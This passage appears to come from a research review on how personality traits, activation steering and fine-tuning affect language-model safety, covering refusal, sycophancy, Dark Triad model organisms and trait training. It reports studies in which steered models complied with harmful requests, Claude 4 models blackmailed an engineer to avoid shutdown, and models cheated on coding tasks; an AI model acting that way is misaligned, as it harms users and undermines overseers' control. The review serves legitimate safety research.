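Li and colleagues partly explain these results by the cosine between each trait's direction and the refusal direction, which the last column of the table gives as an average over the eight steered layers. The cosine is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. On Llama, the conscientiousness and agreeableness directions point slightly away from the refusal direction, so steering towards these traits weakens refusal a little. The neuroticism direction points slightly towards the refusal direction.

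For four of the five traits (all but extraversion), the sign of the cosine correctly predicts which end of the trait is more dangerous. The cosine's size is a less reliable guide to the size of the difference in ASR, since neuroticism has one of the smallest cosines and the largest difference. The cosines also don't explain why steering towards *low* conscientiousness, which should strengthen refusal, still gave an ASR of 29.5%.

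A rough calculation suggests that even such small cosines could matter. Steering towards both conscientiousness and agreeableness moves an activation about 0.33 units against refusal at each layer. If these shifts added up over eight layers, the total would be 2.6 units. The length of the refusal direction on Llama, which under the usual calculation is the gap between refused and answered prompts, grows from 2.5 at layer 8 to 7.7 at layer 24. The total shift would be about a third of the gap at layer 24, which could tip many requests from refusal to compliance but seems too little to account for an ASR of 82% on its own.

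Li and colleagues suggest that steering also strengthens the model's general helpfulness. In one example, the steered model called plagiarism a "vital" part of academic work and then gave organised advice on getting away with it. The steering direction seems to encode thoroughness and eagerness to help, but not the respect for rules that psychologists include in conscientiousness.

This would also explain why prompting and steering can give different results. A description in the prompt lets the model draw on everything it associates with a conscientious person, including a reluctance to help people cheat, whereas the steering direction contains only what differed between the paired sentences. If those sentences were mostly about tidiness and planning, the direction would have little to do with law-breaking.

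### Models that steering barely affected

On Gemma and the larger Qwen model, steering made almost no difference, whichever profile Li and colleagues chose.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Average ASR, prompted profiles | Average ASR, steered profiles | Range, steered profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% | 8.7–81.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% | 9.5–11.7% |
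| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% | 1.3–44.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 1.5–5.2% |

Li and colleagues interpret the near-constant ASR on Gemma and Qwen as robustness to steering, but it may equally mean that the steering was too weak to change the character. They used a strength of 1 on every model, but a steering vector of fixed length has less effect when activations have larger norms, and these norms can differ greatly between models. They matched steering to prompting only on Llama. Until someone does the same on Gemma and Qwen, the results on these two models are weak evidence either way about the effect of traits.

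The smaller Qwen model is more informative because steering did affect some profiles. The conscientious and agreeable profile rose from 7.5% when prompted to 23.5% when steered, a similar but weaker effect than on Llama. High conscientiousness alone gave only 3.5% and high agreeableness alone 8.0%, so the combination did more harm than either trait suggests. The cosines between traits and refusal had the same signs as on Llama, but steering towards high conscientiousness was slightly safer than steering towards low, so models with similar geometry can behave differently.

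The reversal also occurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. Its ASR was 6.3% with the conscientious and agreeable profile in the prompt. When it was steered toward the same profile at a strength of 1, its ASR was 51.2%, compared with 33.8% for low conscientiousness. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, showed no clear reversal even at a strength of 4.

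### Keeping a character stable at run time

Prompted traits can fade, and pressure can build up over a conversation. Xu and colleagues found that the share of unsafe conversations rose with every round. These are reasons to monitor a model's character while it is running, instead of describing it once at the start.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses directions in a model's activations to monitor and control character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) also uses an activation direction, one that separates the assistant from other characters, and aims to stabilise the model's default persona.

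Steering can in principle be limited to moments when the character drifts. If $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1 for the desired character and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable position along it, a program could apply

$$\tilde h = h + \max\left(0,\ \tau - h\cdot\hat v\right)\hat v$$

With $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\tau$ = 2, an activation of (1, 0.5) is at position 1 along $\hat v$, so the program would move it to (1.6, 1.3), which is at position 2. It would not change an activation already at position 3. Constant steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those already at or above $\tau$.

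In Li and colleagues' prompting experiments, the neutral assistant prompt was safer than most of the human characters, which offers some support for holding a model near its assistant persona. Steering toward a helpful, thorough character might weaken refusal, though, as steering toward conscientiousness did on Llama. Developers would need to measure ASR on each model with the steering switched on, because a safe result from prompting the same character doesn't predict the effect of steering.

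### Do prosocial traits and harm avoidance share structure?

The case for LPA depends on a model's representations of desirable traits overlapping with whatever makes it avoid harm. On Llama 3.1 8B they do overlap, but with the wrong sign. LPA's three traits are conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism), and all of them point away from refusal, in the direction that should weaken it.

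The steering results don't contradict LPA's good results on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the steered model. LPA changes the weights so that the model keeps rejecting bad descriptions of itself under attack, and it can do so without moving activations along these trait directions. But the steering results make it unlikely that LPA works by making the model's activations look more conscientious and agreeable. Researchers could check this by measuring how far LPA moves activations along each trait direction and along the refusal direction.

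The content of the traits may matter more than their names. Li and colleagues describe high agreeableness with words such as "cooperative", "trusting" and "generous", which would suit an assistant that does whatever users ask. LPA's negative items, such as "I take advantage of others" and "I insult people", are about mistreating someone. A direction computed only from sentences about refusing to harm others might align with refusal even if the direction for agreeableness as a whole does not. If so, the part of a prosocial personality that is useful for safety would be a fairly narrow concern about harm, and much of the rest, including tidiness, warmth and eagerness to please, would be irrelevant or even a hindrance.

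## Fine-tuning models on warm and on antagonistic personalities

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights, as latent personality alignment (LPA) does, but no adversary disturbs the activations during training, so it shows what personality data can do alone. Researchers have fine-tuned models on warm conversations and on the questionnaire answers of an antagonistic person. Training on warm conversations has often made models less truthful and has not reliably made them safer. Training on antagonistic answers changed models' choices in moral dilemmas, so training on questionnaire items can affect more than questionnaire scores, at least when the answers are antagonistic.

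### Warmth and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the best-known experiment on warmth, described in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT from ShareGPT, a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

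The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

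The warm models still declined about as many harmful AdvBench requests as the originals. But Ibrahim and colleagues had deliberately kept refusals as one of six equally common types of training conversation, so the models were also trained to refuse warmly. The result shows that a model can be made warmer and still refuse harmful requests when its training data include warm refusals.

### Warmth or retraining?

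Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model whether or not the data is warm in tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three models on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, with the replies either unchanged or rewritten to be warm. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on the unchanged replies lowered arithmetic accuracy from 39% to 25%, while accuracy was 41% after training on the warm ones. The TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. Warmth had little effect on safety. Compared with the models trained on unchanged replies, the warm models gave safe answers to harmful prompts 5 percentage points less often on Llama, 3 points less often on DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points more often on Qwen3-8B.

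Ibrahim and colleagues also controlled for this by retraining three of their larger models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining alone did not cause their result on those models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and included two models with only 8 billion parameters, which probably forget more easily. *Objective Matters* (2026) likewise reports that the choice of training objective starts to affect robustness to attack as the amount of training grows.

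A second experiment by Shi and colleagues weakens the claim in their paper's title. They wrote two sets of answers to the same 4,803 prompts, one warm throughout and one in a tone suited to the task, such as firm answers to users seeking agreement. All three models scored lower on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, when trained on the uniformly warm answers: 27% versus 42% for Llama, 22% versus 51% for Qwen, and 55% versus 62% for DeepSeek. Warmth makes models less honest in some conversations but is harmless in others, and training a model to be warm everywhere doesn't teach it the difference.

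### Harmful requests after warmth training

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether warmth also makes models comply with harmful requests. The low agreeableness in the title refers to the users in the training conversations, who are blunt, sceptical and hard to please, while the assistant stays warm and tries to calm things down.

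They ran three experiments on four models. The first compared existing collections of emotional conversations, with 1,431 examples each. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote about 3,000 ShareGPT exchanges, changing the assistant's replies, the user's messages or both. The third repeated two of these versions with 1,000 mental-health conversations. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

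| Experiment and training data | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: starting model | 36.7 | 94.3 | 40.0 | 59.7 |
| 1: EmpatheticDialogues | 59.0 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| 1: disagreeable users | 34.3 | 51.3 | 36.0 | 43.3 |
| 2: starting model | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| 2: warm replies | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| 2: disagreeable users | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
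| 2: disagreeable users, warm replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |
| 3: starting model | 39.3 | 95.3 | 51.0 | 59.3 |
| 3: warm replies | 25.0 | 60.7 | 74.0 | 61.0 |
| 3: disagreeable users, warm replies | 8.0 | 34.0 | 66.0 | 52.7 |

Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth training weakens safety, but it did so in only some of the models they tested. Training on replies rewritten to be warm made two of the four models less safe in the second experiment, and only Qwen clearly less safe in the third. Pairing the warm replies with disagreeable users had a more consistent effect. Models trained on these conversations gave fewer harmful answers than models trained on warm replies alone in all eight cases, although only three of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a second set of 265 prompts, mostly written as attacks, these models did better in seven of eight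 cases, but in six they still failed to refuse more than 60% of the prompts.

In the second experiment, the safest version on every model except Mistral made the users disagreeable and left the replies unchanged. The protection came from examples of an assistant dealing with people who were hard to please. When Cheung and Yang then made those replies warmer, harmful answers rose on three of the four models, from 18% to 42% on SmolLM3. Warmer replies therefore seem to make models less safe even when the users are disagreeable.

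Llama is the most interesting case for replacing refusal data, because it refused almost nothing at the start. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 96% to 22% without any safety labels. However, Llama may have learned refusal indirectly from the training data. Cheung and Yang write that their source data contained no explicit refusals. But they balanced their ShareGPT sample by type of query, and refusals were one of the types in Ibrahim and colleagues' version of this procedure. For the paired version, Cheung and Yang also told GPT-4o to "refuse harmful requests when needed" as it rewrote the replies. Those replies could have passed on some of GPT-4o's own safety training.

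The scoring is another weakness. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry". A model trained to soothe irritated users may often apologise even when it isn't refusing. When asked for ways to torture someone, the paired model apologised and said it wasn't sure what the user meant. That answer is safe, but it looks more like confusion than a considerate refusal.

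The measurements offer little support for Cheung and Yang's suggestion that their data separate a warmth direction in the model's activations from a direction for complying with harmful requests. On Llama, the average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.029 after ordinary warmth training and 0.026 after paired training, although the second model gave half as many harmful answers. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the warmth and compliance directions were almost separate in both models.

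### Agreeableness and sycophancy

Warmth is mostly a matter of style, whereas agreeableness includes a willingness to give way. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* notes that psychologists first treated compliance as part of agreeableness, and that research on people links it to both agreeableness and conscientiousness. This is awkward for LPA, which trains both traits, because a safe model has to refuse harmful requests.

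*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) measured how agreeableness relates to sycophancy in role-play. Each of 13 small open models played 275 characters, rated every character's agreeableness on questionnaire items, and responded to 4,950 opinions presented with a request for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 8B but was −0.48 on GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model.

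Still, most characters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. On Llama, the assistant scored 0.36 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 1, while the characters averaged 0.05. The published correlation and spread imply that a character two standard deviations above average in agreeableness would score only about 0.19. An assistant's sycophancy evidently has sources other than agreeableness.

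Shah and colleagues used only the agreeableness items on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. They left out the scale's other two parts, morality (dealing honestly) and modesty (not thinking oneself better than others), which might have related differently to sycophancy. The keyword scoring also rewards any disagreement, so a character who contradicts everyone looks perfectly truthful.

Making a model less sycophantic can also make it less kind. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in long conversations. They were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it made seven of them fail more often to acknowledge users' feelings. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect on two of the four models tested with it. Kindness and a lack of sycophancy both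 matter in a supportive conversation, but simply making a model more or less agreeable trades one for the other.

### A request that divides the traits

Suppose a nurse writes to a model at the end of a night shift. She missed the two o'clock check on a patient, who turned out to be fine. She has an unforgiving supervisor and asks the model for a convincing note saying she made the check on time.

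| Part of the trait | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness: cooperation, sympathy for the nurse | write the note |
| Agreeableness: concern for the patient | decline, but the patient seems unharmed |
| Conscientiousness: following rules | decline, because records must be accurate |
| Conscientiousness: thoroughness | make the note convincing, if the model writes it |

The safe answer is to refuse to write the false note and offer to help the nurse write a truthful late entry and explain the mistake to her supervisor. This requires both sympathy for the nurse and respect for the rule, but the rule must take priority. Training that raises both traits does not establish that priority, because questionnaire items measure each trait separately and never measure which should come first when they conflict.

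The patient, who might suffer, is also absent from the conversation, while the nurse is present and upset. Training a model to be more agreeable makes it more likely to write the note if its concern is mainly for whoever is speaking, but could make it less likely to if its concern extends to the patient.

Conscientiousness is similarly ambiguous. A model can be dutiful towards the hospital's rules or the user's instructions, and an item such as "Shirk my duties" doesn't specify which duties count.

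### Fine-tuning on Dark Triad items

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing LPA's kind of data without an adversary. They fine-tuned seven models (four from OpenAI, two from Google's Gemini family and Llama 3.3 70B) on questionnaire items answered as an extremely antagonistic person would answer them. Each training reply consisted only of a statement of strong agreement or strong disagreement. They reworded some items so that half the correct replies were agreement and half disagreement, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer.

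The models then responded five times to each of 20 moral dilemmas and six choices between honesty and lying. In half the dilemmas, causing harm would prevent a greater harm. In the other half, the harm was unacceptable even when judged by its consequences. The last row of the table shows the calculated results for random answers.

| Training items | Accepts unjustified harm | Accepts harm that prevents worse | Selfish lies, out of 3 | Helpful truths, out of 3 |
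|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| 36 on Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| 40 on narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| 64 on psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All of them, about 140 | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' choices, but it may not have made them antagonistic. On three of the four measures, it moved their results towards those of random guessing. Lulla and colleagues also acknowledge that the models overfitted to short replies and lost some of their ability to follow instructions.

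In dilemmas where harm prevents something worse, the original models accepted harm about half the time, and the trained models accepted it about 70% of the time. Guessing can't explain this increase, and a general habit of saying yes is an unlikely cause because the training replies were balanced. This is the clearest change in behaviour, but also the hardest to call bad, because many utilitarians would defend accepting harm in these cases.

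The training items were also fairly close to the tests. The Machiavellian models learned to disagree that "There is no excuse for lying to someone else", and OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the 64 psychopathy items. Most of the narcissism items are about vanity and leadership, yet the models trained on them told the most lies, which is better evidence that a trait can spread. A system prompt also described each model as a simulator of personality profiles whose behaviour should reflect the trained traits, so the models only had to infer from their training which personality to act out.

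Lulla and colleagues also trained "light" models on the same questionnaire items with the opposite answers, an experiment more relevant to safety training. These models scored well below the originals on a Dark Triad questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. The researchers plotted the light models' moral choices and lies in a supplement but based their conclusions about behaviour on the dark models. They did not test any of the models on harmful requests. The experiment supports the claim that training on questionnaire items can influence behaviour, but it does not show whether training on desirable answers would make a model refuse harmful requests more often.

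Short replies may also be a poor way to convey a trait. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) used 140 items from similar questionnaires to search for Dark Triad features inside a model. Explanations of two or three sentences produced a usable contrast between an antagonistic and a kind character, but replies that only stated agreement or disagreement did not. LPA's fixed answers have the same limitation, although fine-tuning may extract more from such replies than a search for features does.

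### Would honesty-humility fit better?

Honesty-humility, the sixth trait in the HEXACO model, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People high in it don't flatter others to get favours, and they don't cheat even when they could get away with it. Low honesty-humility is part of what the Dark Triad traits have in common. In HEXACO, agreeableness is a separate trait that is mainly about patience and forgiveness, so a developer could in principle strengthen honesty without making a model more accommodating.

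This distinction is useful for studying sycophancy because a sincere person can be gentle and still disagree. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes representing sycophancy as combinations of HEXACO trait directions in a model's activations, with different combinations for different causes. Tests of whether adding or removing those traits changes sycophancy were still being planned.

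The existing evidence does not favour honesty-humility over agreeableness. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to set models' HEXACO traits, then asked ambiguous questions that invite stereotypes. A score of 0 means no bias, and 100 means that every answer follows the stereotype. High honesty-humility lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 1.6 to 0.7, and high agreeableness lowered it to 0.5. Neither improved Llama 3.1 70B. Low agreeableness increased bias more than low honesty-humility did. It raised Llama's score from 1.5 to 6.4, while low honesty-humility raised it to 2.7. The researchers also warn that adjusting traits to reduce bias and toxicity can produce unwanted flattery, which a test of stereotypes would not detect.

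Refusing harmful requests is a harder case. Honesty-humility is about not exploiting others for one's own gain, but a model that explains how to make a nerve agent gains nothing and may be telling the truth. It should refuse out of concern for the people the user might kill. HEXACO treats altruism as a blend of several traits, so honesty-humility items would cover that concern only in part. The comparison of 192 models by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is consistent with this, since truthfulness and strictness about refusals were almost unrelated.

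Honesty-humility therefore looks more useful against deception and flattery than against requests for help with weapons. Testing this would be easy, because the IPIP includes HEXACO scales. Researchers could train copies of one model on either honesty-humility items or the same number of agreeableness items, with and without LPA's adversary, and measure each copy's sycophancy, over-refusal and attack success rate. To cover harmful requests as well, they would probably need a third set of items, about concern for people outside the conversation.

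## Training desirable traits through realistic conversations and explanations

Developers can train a trait by giving a model realistic requests and rewarding the answers a truthful or careful assistant would give, rather than by using questionnaire items that describe the trait. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published experiments of this kind, and their models also improved in situations well beyond those used in training. But the traits did not come from personality questionnaires, and much of the data dealt with risk and wrongdoing, so these results are only indirect evidence for latent personality alignment (LPA).

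### Anthropic's trait preference models

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this approach at Anthropic. In Constitutional AI, a language model, instead of a human rater, compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The researchers chose five traits to discourage in the model: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and a tendency to seek risk.

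For each trait, they had a model write questions likely to bring it out, and another model wrote two answers to each question. A feedback model then read one of four principles for that trait and gave a probability that each answer was the better one. These probabilities trained a preference model, which gives any answer a score $s$. In its usual form, the loss for a pair of answers A and B is

$$L = -p_A \log \sigma(s_A - s_B) - p_B \log \sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

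where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the feedback model's probabilities and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the feedback model prefers A with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same score and 0.33 when A scores 2 points higher. Reinforcement learning can then use the scores as rewards.

The tests resembled a personality questionnaire, with items such as whether the model would say that it should shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. LPA does the reverse, training on questionnaire items and testing on requests. The trait preference model recognised the unwanted answers better than models trained on human feedback did. It also recognised expressions of the Dark Triad traits with what Kundu and colleagues call acceptable accuracy, although none of its five training traits was a Dark Triad trait.

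Training against power-seeking did not fully teach the trait model to recognise ordinary harms such as harmful advice. On pairs of answers that people had compared for harmlessness, it did clearly worse than a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger trait models were better at recognising the traits but worse at this task.

Kundu and colleagues got better results when they replaced the trait principles with nine versions of a broader one, "do what's best for humanity", and generated 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. The new preference model detected ordinary harm better than the one trained on human judgements. Crowdworkers rated a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained with this model almost as harmless as an assistant trained specifically to avoid harmful answers.

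This result is unusually relevant because the starting model had received human feedback only on helpfulness, so it was closer to a model without refusal training than any that LPA's developers used. However, the broad standard still depended on the feedback model knowing what harm was, because some principles required it to judge directly which answer was less of a threat to humanity or showed a preference for avoiding harm. Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

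### Character training from first-person statements

Anthropic introduced what it calls character training in 2024. The method started from first-person trait statements and used Constitutional AI to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but the company did not publish it in full. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

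One study described each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a secretly malicious one, with a list of about ten first-person statements. The statements resemble questionnaire items, but the model is not trained to agree or disagree with them. Instead, a larger model reads the list and answers ordinary prompts in character, and the smaller model answers the same prompts without the list. The smaller model is then trained to prefer the larger model's answers. Afterwards, the smaller model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on those too.

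The characters were fairly stable. In one test, the original model gave the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. It scored between 0.66 and 0.84 (1 is perfect) for models trained only on the larger model's answers, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models also trained on their own reflections and conversations. The trained models also kept their characters better than prompted or steered models when users told them to stop role-playing.

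Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious character lost general ability, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. They did not run a benchmark of harmful requests. In their one published example of a doubtful request, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama refused, and so did five of its trained versions, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing manner more than content, which is a reason to measure refusals separately rather than assume that a kinder character refuses more.

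### OpenAI's fifteen traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest published test of trait training. The weak correlations between alignment tests across OpenAI's models had encouraged them, and they drew their traits from recurring concerns in AI alignment research. The table lists the seven traits they tested directly, with scores from 0 to 1 on new conversations of the same kind.

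| Trait | What a good answer does | Ordinary training | Trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | makes the strongest claim the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Metacognitive transparency | shows its assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Corrigibility | accepts correction, oversight and shutdown | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Downside-aware planning | finds hazards early and prefers reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
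| Power-asymmetry awareness | protects the weaker party's safety and choices | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | relies on open criteria instead of prestige | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Universalizable fairness | applies the same standard if the parties swap places | 0.532 | 0.764 |

The other eight traits include helping in ways that protect people, staying firm while calming a conflict, following a task's rules, and giving useful advice in a short answer. A few of the fifteen traits resemble parts of conscientiousness or agreeableness, but none came from a psychological model.

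A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, which include health, law, engineering, games, mathematics and national security. The conversations involve conflicting interests, missing facts or pressure from the user, so that neither plain helpfulness nor a blanket refusal is good enough.

In one of them, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for an important visit in 50 minutes. The firmware controls the brightness, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. In a good answer, the assistant first looks for a solution that leaves the firmware alone. If an update is unavoidable, it should cover only a few robots on their chargers, with clear conditions for stopping and a way to undo the change.

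Each conversation came with a rubric listing what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid. A rubric can settle a conflict that questionnaire items don't. For the nurse's false note, for example, it could prioritize accurate records over sympathy for her.

The trait conversations made up 5% of the training mix. In simplified form, reinforcement learning maximised

$$J(\theta) = 0.95\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[r_S(x,y)\big] + 0.05\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[r_T(x,y)\big]$$

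Here $y$ is the model's answer to a prompt $x$, $S$ is the standard training data with reward $r_S$, and $T$ is the trait conversations with reward $r_T$. The baseline model trained only on standard data, with the same amount of computation. The researchers could then change $T$ or $r_T$ separately to see how each affected the results.

### Improvements beyond the training data

The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice. The average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The evaluations covered deception, flattery, harmful advice and reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task.

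Variants of the training data gave stronger evidence that the effect spreads:

| Trait data | Reward | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | trait rubrics | better on 44 of 53 evaluations |
| No health or science | trait rubrics | similar gains on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | trait rubrics | better on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average |
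| All twelve domains | general helpfulness | no significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

The health-only run is the most striking because its training conversations had nothing to do with programming, yet the score for avoiding cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Of the 17 improvements, 14 were significant, and there was one significant decline. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the result surprised them at first. It is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

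The helpfulness control used the same conversations but rewarded the model for being helpful and following instructions. It produced no significant gain, so exposure to difficult situations was not enough to improve the results. The trait rewards significantly raised scores on 7 of the same 10 evaluations. Part of their advantage may have come from their detail, since a rubric written for one conversation probably gives a more precise signal than a general standard of helpfulness. A control with equally detailed rubrics about something else, such as clear writing, would separate the effect of the detail from the effect of the traits.

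The trait-trained model also became more capable. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. These gains make the alignment results harder to interpret. A more capable model will also do better on some alignment tests, for instance because it knows more facts or has less need to cheat on a coding task. The published error bars reflect differences between test questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training run.

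Gains were smaller on realistic inputs. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, processed to protect privacy. The trait-trained model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 must therefore have been about 11.5 points. Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, which might explain part of the difference, but the evaluations also measured different things.

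### More refusals

The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time across the alignment evaluations examined for refusals, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Many of these evaluations contain requests that a model should refuse. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To find out whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. However, seven of the 20 tested the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on those was 20 points, compared with about 6 points on the other 13. On two of those 13, scheming and deceptive reasoning, the difference almost disappeared, so extra refusals may explain much of the improvement there.

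Refusals therefore account for some of the effect, and a change in how the model answers accounts for the rest. The trait-trained model also cheated less on impossible coding tasks, and refusals can't explain that improvement because it refused those tasks less often than the baseline did.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

The researchers also tried to push the models towards bad behaviour by placing a description of a character before each conversation. They then measured performance on five health and mental-health evaluations.

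| Character in the prompt | Baseline model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless, misleading medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Character that gives disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful, helpful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

When the prompt described a misleading adviser, the baseline lost nearly two thirds of its score and the trait-trained model lost about a quarter. Both models improved by similar amounts when the prompt described a careful adviser, so trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions. These prompts are much milder than the optimised jailbreaks in the LPA studies, and all the evaluations were about health, one of the training domains.

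In a second test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | −0.27 | −0.16 |

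The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice, but its behavior on other subjects worsened much less than the other model's. This comparison is weaker than those in the rest of the study because the other model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model equally resistant. They could check by fine-tuning their usual baseline in the same way.

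### Anthropic's experiments with reasons

Anthropic studied a different failure, agentic misalignment. In its tests, a model works on its own in a fictional company and has a chance to do something unethical to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training data intended to prevent such behavior. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

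| Additional training data | Amount | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics more | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the first set of dilemmas, the AI always did the right thing but often said little about why. For the next version, the researchers generated answers under instructions about values such as honesty and openness, then removed the instructions before training. The model learned far more from these answers.

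In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This data worked as well as imitations of the test with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although its situations were less like the test. Models trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment. This is good evidence that training can carry over from what a model recommends to what it does, a link that the questionnaire studies often failed to find.

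The quality of the answers was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, so conversations about ethics did little good by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrated actions. Their experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the rewriting could also have improved the advice itself.

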